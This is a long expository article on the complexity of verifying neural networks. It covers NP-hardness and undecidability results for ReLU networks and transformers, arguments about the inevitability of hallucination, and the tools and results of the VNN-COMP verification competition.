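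For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer, in time roughly proportional to n^(hd). They also show that, for any fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to d if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* holds. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP and implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

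Their proof starts from another puzzle. The nodes of a graph have k colours, and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each node has a code number that an input takes as its value to select that node. The code numbers come from a *Sidon set*, in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 5 and 7. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes, and neurons in the hidden layer can raise the output for sums that correspond to an edge. The largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the puzzle has a solution, and at least 1 less if it doesn't.

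Having few inputs no longer helps when the network can have many layers. A tent of twice the height rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy gives a function with two peaks and four linear pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so fifty copies, with 100 neurons in total, give about 10¹⁵. Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers can grow.

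Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer. They conclude that the computation needed to certify such a network depends on its depth and not on its width.

### Rounded numbers

Rounding numbers, as real hardware does, leaves finitely many possible inputs, but the problem is still hard. If each input to the 3-SAT network can only be 0 or 1, the penalties are always 0, and some input still makes the clause scores add up to m if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Trying every input would take 2ⁿ runs of the network.

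Rounding inside the network can make verification harder. According to Isac and colleagues, earlier work showed that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to the individual bits of numbers. PSPACE is probably much larger than NP. But not every rounded network is harder to verify than its idealised version. If we write each input in, say, 8 bits, and can run the network and check the specification quickly at any one input, then a bad input is a short proof that the specification fails, so deciding whether one exists is still in NP.

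A proof about the idealised network also doesn't automatically cover the rounded one, because when the output is near a threshold, a rounding error may push it across.

### Smooth activations

Many networks use a smooth curve in place of max(0, t). Two common choices are the sigmoid, eᵗ/(eᵗ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1. These networks have no linear pieces, so going through on-off patterns doesn't work.

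If the target is also smooth or piecewise linear, a fine enough grid still gives the worst error to any chosen precision. The open problem is deciding exactly whether the worst error reaches a threshold.

Isac and colleagues linked this question to a problem that Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski's algorithm decides whether statements about real numbers are true, but it doesn't cover statements that use the exponential function eˣ, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide those. Isac and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if one exists for verifying networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU is ln(1 + max(0, t)).

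One direction is simple because the equation y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and tanh and NLReLU can be translated similarly. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could therefore answer any question about the network.

For the other direction, they had to express multiplication and exponentials as questions about a network. Such a question can ask for inputs that make certain neurons equal, which amounts to solving equations. For a number x between 0 and 1, let a be the number whose sigmoid is x and let b be the number whose tanh is x. Then

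a − 2b + ln(1 + x) = ln x.

For x = 0.5, this gives 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, which is ln 0.5. Logarithms make it possible to multiply, since ln(uv) = ln u + ln v for positive u and v. By a theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie, a verification algorithm can then settle every statement in Tarski's problem.

The ln(1 + x) in the formula comes from NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues say they can't yet avoid it. For ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks, only the simple direction holds, so a "no" to Tarski's question wouldn't show that verifying them is undecidable. There is some reason to expect that it is decidable. *Verisig* (2018) includes a proof that exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if *Schanuel's conjecture*, an unproved statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. For networks with one hidden layer, mild assumptions about the weights are enough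 without the conjecture.

Allowing a tolerance makes the question decidable again, but it is still hard. In this version, the algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of a forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In the remaining cases it may give either answer, much like the tolerant test for error flags. Bournez and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, even with at most six neurons per layer.

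### Worst cases and trained networks

None of these proofs shows that a particular trained network is hard to check. NP-hardness means that, if P is not equal to NP, every algorithm is slow on some networks as they get larger. The proofs build those networks from logic puzzles and graphs, and training on X-rays or flight data may never produce similar ones.

Katz and colleagues checked 45 networks from a prototype system that warns drones of possible collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which gave too many "on" and "off" patterns to check one by one. But they still proved several properties, including that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program could ignore many of the neurons during the search, and it split the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when it had to.

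Restricting the region of inputs often helps for the same reason. If we only care about inputs to the tent between 0.6 and 0.7, both neurons are always on, and a single linear formula covers every input. In a larger network, interval arithmetic may show that most neurons never switch within a small region, which leaves far fewer patterns to check. Current tools rely on this and have handled much larger networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) obtained a complete proof of one property for a large image classifier, although they note that such methods take exponential time in the worst case.

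Developers can also choose a type of network for which some questions are easy to answer. Froese and colleagues studied *input-convex* networks, whose graph never bends downwards. Developers can compute the Lipschitz constant of such a network in polynomial time if they measure a change in the input by adding up the sizes of the changes in its coordinates. But these networks can't represent many functions, including the tent.

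Anyone can build a network that is hard to check by basing it on a suitable 3-SAT formula. For example, the formula can encode the condition that two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to a given 600-digit number. If that number is the product of two large primes, finding an input with the worst error means finding those primes, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Whether ordinary training ever produces networks this hard to check is an empirical question.

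For many networks, the lack of a formula for the target is a more immediate obstacle than computing time. Sälzer and Lange point out that the linear inequalities they use as specifications can't express that an X-ray shows a hairline fracture.

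## When can no algorithm decide whether a model is right on every input?

The search through on-off patterns always ends because a feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs and neurons. Other models have no such limits. A language model can read texts of many lengths, and a robot may run the same network thousands of times, feeding each result into the next run. For some such models, no algorithm can tell whether they ever make a mistake, even though anyone can check any single answer.

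We can prove this by building a model from any program P that needs no input. The model's inputs are the positive whole numbers, and the right answer is always 0. On input n, the model runs P for n steps and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't.

The error at any n is easy to compute, since the model runs only n steps of P. If P never halts, the model is right everywhere and its worst-case error is 0. If P halts after T steps, the model is wrong at every n from T onward, so its worst-case error is 1. An algorithm that computed the worst-case error of every such model, even to within 0.4, would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

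We have the model's code and the right answer to every input, so the difficulty here doesn't come from missing information. In the earlier example with the bumps, it came from the target, but here the target is "always 0", which is about as simple as a target can be.

If the model is wrong somewhere, we can confirm it by testing the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on until we reach a wrong answer, so "this model is wrong somewhere" is semi-decidable. "This model is right everywhere" is not semi-decidable, because confirming it would mean confirming that P never halts, and no algorithm can do that for every P that never halts.

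It may still be possible to prove that a particular model is right everywhere. If P is a loop that obviously never ends, the proof takes one line. If P searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, proving the model right everywhere means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. If a formal system proves only true statements and a computer can check its proofs, it can't contain a proof for every correct model. Otherwise a program could go through its proofs in order of length and confirm every correct model and no incorrect one, which no algorithm can do.

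The average error is much easier to estimate. Suppose input n has probability 1/2ⁿ. If P halts after T steps, the average error is 1/2^(T−1). We can find it to within a millionth by running P for 20 steps. If P halts in that time, we know T and can calculate the average error exactly. If it doesn't, the average error is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than a millionth.

### Rice's theorem

H. Gordon Rice proved the general form of this result in 1953. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does. Agreeing with f at every input is such a property, and so is agreeing with f at one or more inputs.

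For a computable target f, the proof that no algorithm decides "gives the right answer f(x) at every x" goes like this:

1. Suppose some algorithm decides it.
2. Given any program P, write a new program that, on input x, first runs P and then outputs f(x).
3. If P halts, the new program is right at every input. If P doesn't halt, the new program never outputs anything.
4. The algorithm would therefore tell us whether P halts, which is impossible.

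For another property, replace f with any program that has it. (If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, use one that lacks it.)

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having more than a hundred lines, or of how it runs, such as taking more than a hundred steps on input 5. It also applies to the family of all programs and need not hold for a narrower family, such as feed-forward ReLU networks. The programs in the proof may run forever, whereas most trained models always give an answer. The models in the construction with P also always stop, so it is closer to machine learning in this respect.

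### Tests that would be enough

Software engineers ran into the same limit in the 1970s, when they asked whether a finite set of tests could prove a program correct. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart (1975) called a rule for choosing test sets *reliable* if the program passes either all the test sets it allows or none of them, and *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one allowed test set reveals it. If a rule is both, passing a single allowed test set proves the program correct, because an error would make some allowed test set fail, and then all of them would fail.

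Suppose P halts after 1,000 steps. The rule "test any one number" is valid for the model built from P, but it isn't reliable, because the model passes at 5 and fails at 2,000. The rule "test the number 1" is reliable but not valid.

William Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no algorithm can find a sufficient finite test set for every program. Such a set always exists, because if the program is wrong somewhere, one test at a wrong input is enough, and if it is right everywhere, any test will do. But if an algorithm could find the set for every model built from a program P, we could decide whether P halts by running the tests.

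No formula can calculate a sufficient number of tests from the length of P, either. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the slowest halting Turing machine with five states and two symbols takes 47,176,870 steps when started on a blank tape. The model built from this machine passes more than 47 million tests in a row and is wrong at every input after that. One known six-state machine also halts, but the number of steps it takes has more digits than the universe has atoms.

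A tester might instead try to rule out only particular mistakes. Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin (1982) studied this in *Two Notions of Correctness and Their Relation to Testing*. In one version, the tests have to distinguish the program from a set of similar programs that its author might have written instead. Budd and Angluin related this task to deciding whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input.

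For programs that always stop and a finite list of rivals, finding tests that expose every difference is as hard as deciding equivalence. If we can find such tests for two programs, we can run both programs on them to see whether they are equivalent. Conversely, if we can decide equivalence, we can discard the equivalent rivals and, for each of the others, search for an input on which it differs from the program. Each search ends because such an input exists.

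### Running the same network repeatedly

Some kinds of neural network can carry out the steps of any program P. A *recurrent network* keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it using the same weights at every step. As Bournez and colleagues recount, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the early 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine.

To do this, a network has to store a whole tape in a few numbers. One could write the tape's symbols, 0 and 1, as the binary digits of a fraction. But 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number in binary, so two different tapes would look identical. Siegelmann and Sontag used base 4 instead, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 0110 becomes 0.1331 in base 4, which is 125/256, or about 0.488. A ReLU network can then handle the tape with simple arithmetic:

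- To read the first symbol of a tape x, it computes max(0, 4x − 2) − max(0, 4x − 3). This is 0 if x is at most 0.5 (the first digit is 1) and 1 if x is at least 0.75 (the first digit is 3). No valid tape lies in between.
- To remove that symbol, it multiplies x by 4 and subtracts 1 or 3. In the example, this gives about 0.953, which is 0.331 in base 4.
- To put a new symbol in front, it divides x by 4 and adds 1/4 or 3/4.

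The network stores the tape to the left of the machine's head in one number and the rest of the tape in another. It moves the head by transferring a symbol from one number to the other.

Verification tools usually check every point in a box of inputs, but most of those points don't represent valid tapes. A continuous function can map every point in the box to a valid tape only if it maps them all to the same one. Bournez and colleagues therefore added a number that starts at 0 and permanently rises above 0 once the network reads an invalid digit. They proved that for every Turing machine, there is a ReLU network with four inputs and at most four neurons per hidden layer that simulates the machine when the network's output is repeatedly fed back as its input.

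Engineers face a similar question when they want to know whether a vehicle steered by a network can ever leave its safe region. Formally, the problem is to decide whether some starting point in one box ever leads to a point in another. Its difficulty depends on the limit on how many times the network runs.

- If the limit is a row of marks, so that a thousand runs take a thousand marks to write down, the problem is NP-complete.
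- If the limit is an ordinary number, so that seven digits are enough for a million runs, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME. This class contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, and it lies between PSPACE and EXPSPACE.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable, even for a single starting point.

Without a limit, no algorithm can even estimate the smallest output, over all starting points and all runs, to within 0.2.

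These simulations require exact numbers. Removing a symbol multiplies any rounding error by 4, so k removals multiply it by 4ᵏ. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, enough for only 26 symbols. Bournez and colleagues believe the problem is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, but they haven't proved it.

### Polynomial equations inside a transformer

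The *transformer* is the type of network behind most large language models. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. For each token, an *attention layer* scores the tokens in the text and averages their numbers, usually giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

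Most theorems about verifying transformers concern models that answer "yes" or "no". The *emptiness problem* is to decide whether a given transformer answers "no" to every input. If "no" is always the right answer, this is the same as deciding whether the transformer is right on every input.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that the emptiness problem is undecidable for softmax transformers with just two attention layers and no information about word order. Their proof uses equations such as x² − 2y² = 1, where x and y have to be whole numbers. Let x be the number of a's in a text and y the number of b's. With one end marker, the text has n = x + y + 1 tokens. A transformer can check the equation as follows:

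1. The first attention layer gives every token the same weight. The averages tell each token the fractions x/n, y/n and 1/n.
2. Each a keeps the value x/n, and all other tokens replace it with 0, which a ReLU network can do.
3. The second attention layer averages these values. Since x of the n tokens carry x/n, the result is x²/n². The same method gives y²/n² and 1/n².
4. The transformer answers yes if x²/n² − 2y²/n² − 1/n² is exactly 0.

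For the text "aaabb", n is 6 and the result is 9/36 − 8/36 − 1/36 = 0, so the answer is yes.

If we replace the 2 in the equation with 61 and require at least one b, the transformer looks much the same. But the smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with y above 0 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The transformer therefore outputs no for every text of up to 1.9 billion letters, even though it outputs yes for some text of almost two billion.

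Mathematicians know how to solve equations of this form. But in 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Two attention layers are enough for all of these equations, because introducing new unknowns breaks up higher powers. For example, x³ = 8 becomes z = x² and z·x = 8. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), the case of one softmax layer is still open.

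Sälzer and colleagues also trained small transformers to decide whether the number of b's is at most the number of a's raised to some power from 1 to 5. The best transformers were right on at least 99% of test texts of up to 500 letters, and on at least 94% of those with 501 to 1,000. So training can find polynomial comparisons at least approximately, but the undecidability proof requires them to be exact at every length.

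Undecidability can hold even when precision is limited at each text length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved it for transformers whose number of bits of precision grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the length adds only a constant number of bits. These transformers do use information about word order, and a different kind of attention.

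### Transformers with fixed precision

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied transformers with *unique-hard attention*, where each token takes information only from the token with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The emptiness problem for these transformers is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, even if every number has a fixed number of bits.

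In the proof, the text spells out a long computation and a small transformer checks it:

1. The text consists of blocks. Each block contains a binary number with N digits, a symbol and the separator #. For N = 4, the text might start with 0000a#0001b#0010a#.
2. At each separator, attention finds the previous separator, and the transformer checks that the number has gone up by 1, or back to 0 after the largest number. The blocks therefore form rows of 2ᴺ, and each row describes a tape with 2ᴺ squares.
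3. Attention also finds the most recent earlier block with the same number. This block describes the same square one step earlier, so the transformer can check that the change follows the rules of a given Turing machine. It also checks that neighbouring blocks fit together.
4. The transformer answers yes if every check succeeds and the last row completes the computation.

So the transformer outputs yes on at least one text exactly when the machine can finish its computation on 2ᴺ squares. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

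The shortest text to which the transformer answers "yes" can be extremely long. For example, the machine can fill its tape with zeros and count up in binary until the tape is full of ones. This takes at least 2^(2^N) steps, and the text needs a row for each step. With N = 10, the tape has 1,024 squares and the text has more than 10³⁰⁸ rows. Anyone who tested this transformer only on shorter texts would get "no" every time.

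No algorithm solves the emptiness problem for these transformers in polynomial time, because EXPSPACE is known to be larger than P. The NP-hardness results for feed-forward networks rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether two transformers are equivalent is also EXPSPACE-complete. A company that replaces a large transformer with a smaller one may want to know whether the two agree on every text. If the large one is the target, they agree on every text exactly when the small one has zero error. Deciding equivalence is at least as hard as deciding emptiness, because checking whether a transformer is equivalent to one that outputs "no" on every input is the emptiness problem.

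Bergsträßer and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough by translating each transformer into a formula of *linear temporal logic*, which can express statements such as "every b comes directly after an a". The formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer's description, and an older algorithm can check the formula using memory polynomial in its length.

Transformers are hard to check because a small one can do a job for which a finite automaton, with its fixed number of states and no other memory, may need doubly exponentially many states. Emptiness and equivalence can be decided in polynomial time for deterministic automata, but an automaton that matches the transformer may be too large to write down. Some transformers are easier to check. The emptiness problem is in NEXPTIME if each token can attend only to earlier tokens and ties go to the leftmost one.

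The EXPSPACE result doesn't automatically apply to language models with softmax attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly a softmax transformer with fixed precision can describe such long computations.

### Does every language model make mistakes?

The results so far concern whether an algorithm can find out if a model ever errs. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues instead that every language model errs on some target. It uses the *diagonal argument*, which Georg Cantor invented to prove that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The paper lists all the models and all the possible inputs, then chooses a target that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on.

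| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Target | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong on at least one input. If a program can produce the list and run every model on it, the target is computable too. The list can include each model at every stage of its training. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), it can also include every language model that runs in polynomial time, which covers all those currently proposed. One can make every model wrong on infinitely many inputs by contradicting the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, since each model then recurs infinitely often.

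The weakness of this argument is that the target depends on the list of models. For a single model, the target could be "the opposite of whatever this model answers", which makes the model wrong on every input, but nobody wants a model for that target. For a computable target that people do care about, such as multiplication, some program makes no errors. The theorem does show that no list of this kind contains a perfect model for every computable target. "Hallucination" here means any departure from the target, so a model that answers "I don't know" still hallucinates if the target gives an answer.

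The diagonal argument doesn't limit what we can know about a model's error either. The target and the models are all computable, so we can calculate a model's error at any input, and the construction gives an input where the model is wrong.

Infinitely many errors can still be rare. There are infinitely many square numbers, yet only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but this does not follow. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors on infinitely many inputs will remain, but argues that suitable training data and algorithms can make their probability negligible.

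Such models exist because, for any probability distribution over texts, there is some length that almost no text exceeds. A model with the right answers for all texts up to that length will rarely be wrong, whatever it does with the infinitely many longer ones. However, an alphabet of 27 characters allows about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters, so nobody could build the model by storing the answers in a table. The model would have to learn some rule from far fewer examples, and its low error rate would hold only for that distribution.

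### Machines with finite memory

Real computers aren't Turing machines, because their memory is finite, and this is a common objection to undecidability results. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that transformers can simulate Turing machines, but it also states that the proof needs arbitrary precision and that the result fails if the precision is fixed.

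With finite memory, the opening problem becomes decidable. Suppose program P has b bits of memory, including its current place in the code. It can then be in at most 2ᵇ different states. If it hasn't halted after 2ᵇ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same states forever. The model built from P is wrong at every number from P's halting time onwards, so a single test at n = 2ᵇ shows whether it is ever wrong. But if P has one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, this test could take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps. Some programs can be checked faster, but deciding whether a program with limited memory halts is PSPACE-complete in general, so a polynomial-time method for all programs would mean that the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal.

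Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange compared several limits for transformers. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a transformer outputs yes for at least one text, for each type they studied.

| Limit on the transformer | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length | undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits, texts of any length | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Maximum text length, as an ordinary number | NEXPTIME-complete |
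| Maximum text length, as a row of marks | NP-complete |

Limiting both the length and the precision doesn't make the problem easy. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* shows that it is *co-NP-complete* to decide whether a transformer with two attention layers and one attention head (a single set of scores) per layer never gives a certain output. Co-NP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems where every "no" has a short proof. Here, the proof is an input text that makes the transformer give that output.

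So when memory is finite, an algorithm can decide whether a model is right on every input, but every known algorithm takes too long on some models. How much this matters depends on which models those are. The transformers in the EXPSPACE proof contain compact descriptions of enormous counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such descriptions. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't count so high and may be easier to verify.

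Even undecidable problems can be easy in the cases people care about. C-RASP is a small programming language that researchers use to describe what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far and checks whether the closing ones ever outnumber the opening ones. No algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one text. Yet Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, built a tool that can check whether two such programs agree on texts of every length. It translates the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has fast checkers. On each benchmark they tried, building a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total. The guarantee covers only the C-RASP program, and existing methods can translate only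 idealised transformers into C-RASP.

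## What can verification tools certify in practice?

Checking every on-off pattern of a large network takes far too long, so verification tools bound the output over a whole region of inputs. If the bound doesn't prove the claim, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds the output in each one.

### Bounding the tent

The tent, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), has only two neurons, so we can follow the whole procedure by hand. Suppose we want to prove that its error against the arch x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.3 for x between 0 and 1. Searching through fractions could not prove this.

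The cheapest method is *interval propagation*, which applies interval arithmetic to one step of the network after another:

1. The input x lies between 0 and 1.
2. The first neuron, max(0, x), therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. The second neuron, max(0, x − 0.5), lies between 0 and 0.5.
4. The output is the first neuron minus twice the second, so it lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1.

This range is correct, but it is four times as wide as the true one, which runs from 0 to 0.5. An output of −1 would require the first neuron to be 0, which happens only at x = 0, and the second to be 0.5, which happens only at x = 1. Interval propagation does not track that both neurons receive the same x. Since the arch lies between 0 and 0.25, we can conclude only that the error is at most 1.25.

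Interval propagation's bounds get much looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed output bounds for two image classifiers with a tighter method, then switched to interval propagation in parts of each network. The bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 in one with six such layers.

The tighter method is *linear relaxation*, which encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. The tent's first neuron equals x on the whole domain, so it needs no enclosing. The second is 0 up to x = 0.5 and then climbs to 0.5 at x = 1. It never rises above the line x/2, which joins its two end points. It also never falls below the line λ(x − 0.5), for any slope λ from 0 to 1. We can put these lines into the output, which is x minus twice the second neuron:

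- The upper line shows that the output is at least x − 2·(x/2) = 0.
- The lower line with λ = 1/2 shows that the output is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

This is exactly the true range. The slope matters because with λ = 0 we could only prove that the output is at most x, which can be as large as 1. Current tools adjust the slopes step by step, much as training adjusts weights. In larger networks, even the best slopes usually give a range somewhat wider than the true one.

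An output between 0 and 0.5 and an arch between 0 and 0.25 can differ by at most 0.5, so we still haven't proved the claim. The tool now splits the problem into two cases. If the second neuron is on, x is in the right half of the domain and the error is (1 − x)². If it is off, x is in the left half and the error is x². Neither error exceeds 0.25 in its half, so the claim is true.

If one of the cases had remained open, the tool could have split it again, on another neuron or by halving the range of inputs. This method, called *branch and bound*, saves work because the tool drops each case as soon as a bound settles it. At worst, though, the number of cases still doubles with every neuron, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

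An *incomplete* verifier stops after the bounding step. It is sound, so it never certifies a false claim, but it returns "unknown" whenever its bounds are too loose. A *complete* verifier keeps splitting and would eventually settle every claim about a ReLU network, but in practice people set a time limit, so it can also return "unknown". Many tools start with a quick search for an input that violates the claim.

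### The annual competition

Developers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Each *instance* consists of a network, a claim about its outputs on some region of inputs, and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The time limits for a set of related instances should total at most six hours, so a single instance often gets two minutes or less.

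*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of instances. The networks ranged in size from about a hundred parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. It is a complete verifier that runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on graphics processors.

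α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant.

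The 94% depends heavily on the choice of instances. Nearly a third of them concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

| Networks | Parameters | Claim | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | label stays the same in a box around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | ten safety properties | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000 to 37 million | bounded prediction error, or larger outputs for larger inputs | 194 of 194 |
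| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | two conditions hold in every state | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | label survives small changes to pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | label survives small changes to pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | label survives small changes to pixels | 123 of 200 |

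Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, though some of them allow only one pixel to change. How a network represents its function also matters. One set of instances contains networks that compute the same function as an original but have extra neurons whose state is harder to determine, which makes the same claim harder to prove.

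The shares in the last two rows come from selected pictures, so they are not estimates for pictures in general. Those instances exclude pictures that a simple method could already verify, and the transformer instances also exclude every picture for which their proposers had found a counterexample.

SuperSimple, an entry that doesn't use splitting, gives some idea of how much splitting helps. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation, and then stops. It refuted 1,007 claims, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

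Even long time limits leave some claims undecided. Before the 2026 competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 claims about six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per claim. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one of the wider networks, it ran out of time on 14%.

Training for certifiability also lowers accuracy. One of Kaulen's networks labels 83.5% of small colour pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network still gives the correct label after any change of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range in every colour value. A network trained to be certifiable for changes of up to 8/255 labels only 57.2% of unchanged pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5% of the pictures.

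### Larger networks and transformers

Memory is often the first thing to run out. A tool has to store the coefficients of the enclosing lines as well as the weights, and the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons already take about 4 GB.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting this load between two graphics processors. When they divided both the weights and the line coefficients, peak memory on each processor fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB, but this required interval propagation inside deeper networks, which produced the deviation of 792 mentioned above. When they divided only the stored weights and reassembled each layer just before using it, the bounds were identical to those from one processor, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. Neither method removes the bottleneck in branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes take up more memory than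 the weights.

Transformers present another difficulty because an attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method by Shi and colleagues always uses the same one of these bounds. If that bound is q, then at q = 1 and k = 0 the method gives an upper bound of 1, although the product is 0.

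The smaller of q and k would be a better bound, but its graph has a crease, and the number of flat pieces can grow exponentially as the tool carries such bounds through the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way around this by writing the crease as a ReLU:

min(q, k) = q − max(0, q − k).

The tool can now enclose this ReLU between straight lines, as it did with the tent's second neuron. Since max(0, q − k) is at least λ(q − k), the product is at most (1 − λ)q + λk. With λ = 1/2, the bound at q = 1 and k = 0 falls from 1 to 0.5. The tool can choose a different λ for each product.

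Liu and colleagues tested new bounds on ten small models that classify text as positive or negative. They checked 1,400 claims that the classification stays the same when the numbers representing certain words change slightly. The new bounds were tighter for most of the claims but took longer to compute. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

The transformers in the competition are simplified too. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and the proposers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. These models label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

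One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 claims about these transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but these instances are a poor test of it, because the proposers had searched hard for counterexamples and removed the pictures where they found any. A false proof would therefore probably go unnoticed, as the proposers themselves warn. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, where counterexamples were available.

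For networks too large for exact methods, two of the tools can use conformal prediction instead. It scales better, but its guarantees, like others based on sampling, are only probabilistic.

### Stability in place of correctness

Most claims about image and text classifiers in the competition don't refer to the target function because, as Bollig pointed out, nobody can write it down. So researchers take a picture with a known label and check whether the model gives the same label to every picture near it.

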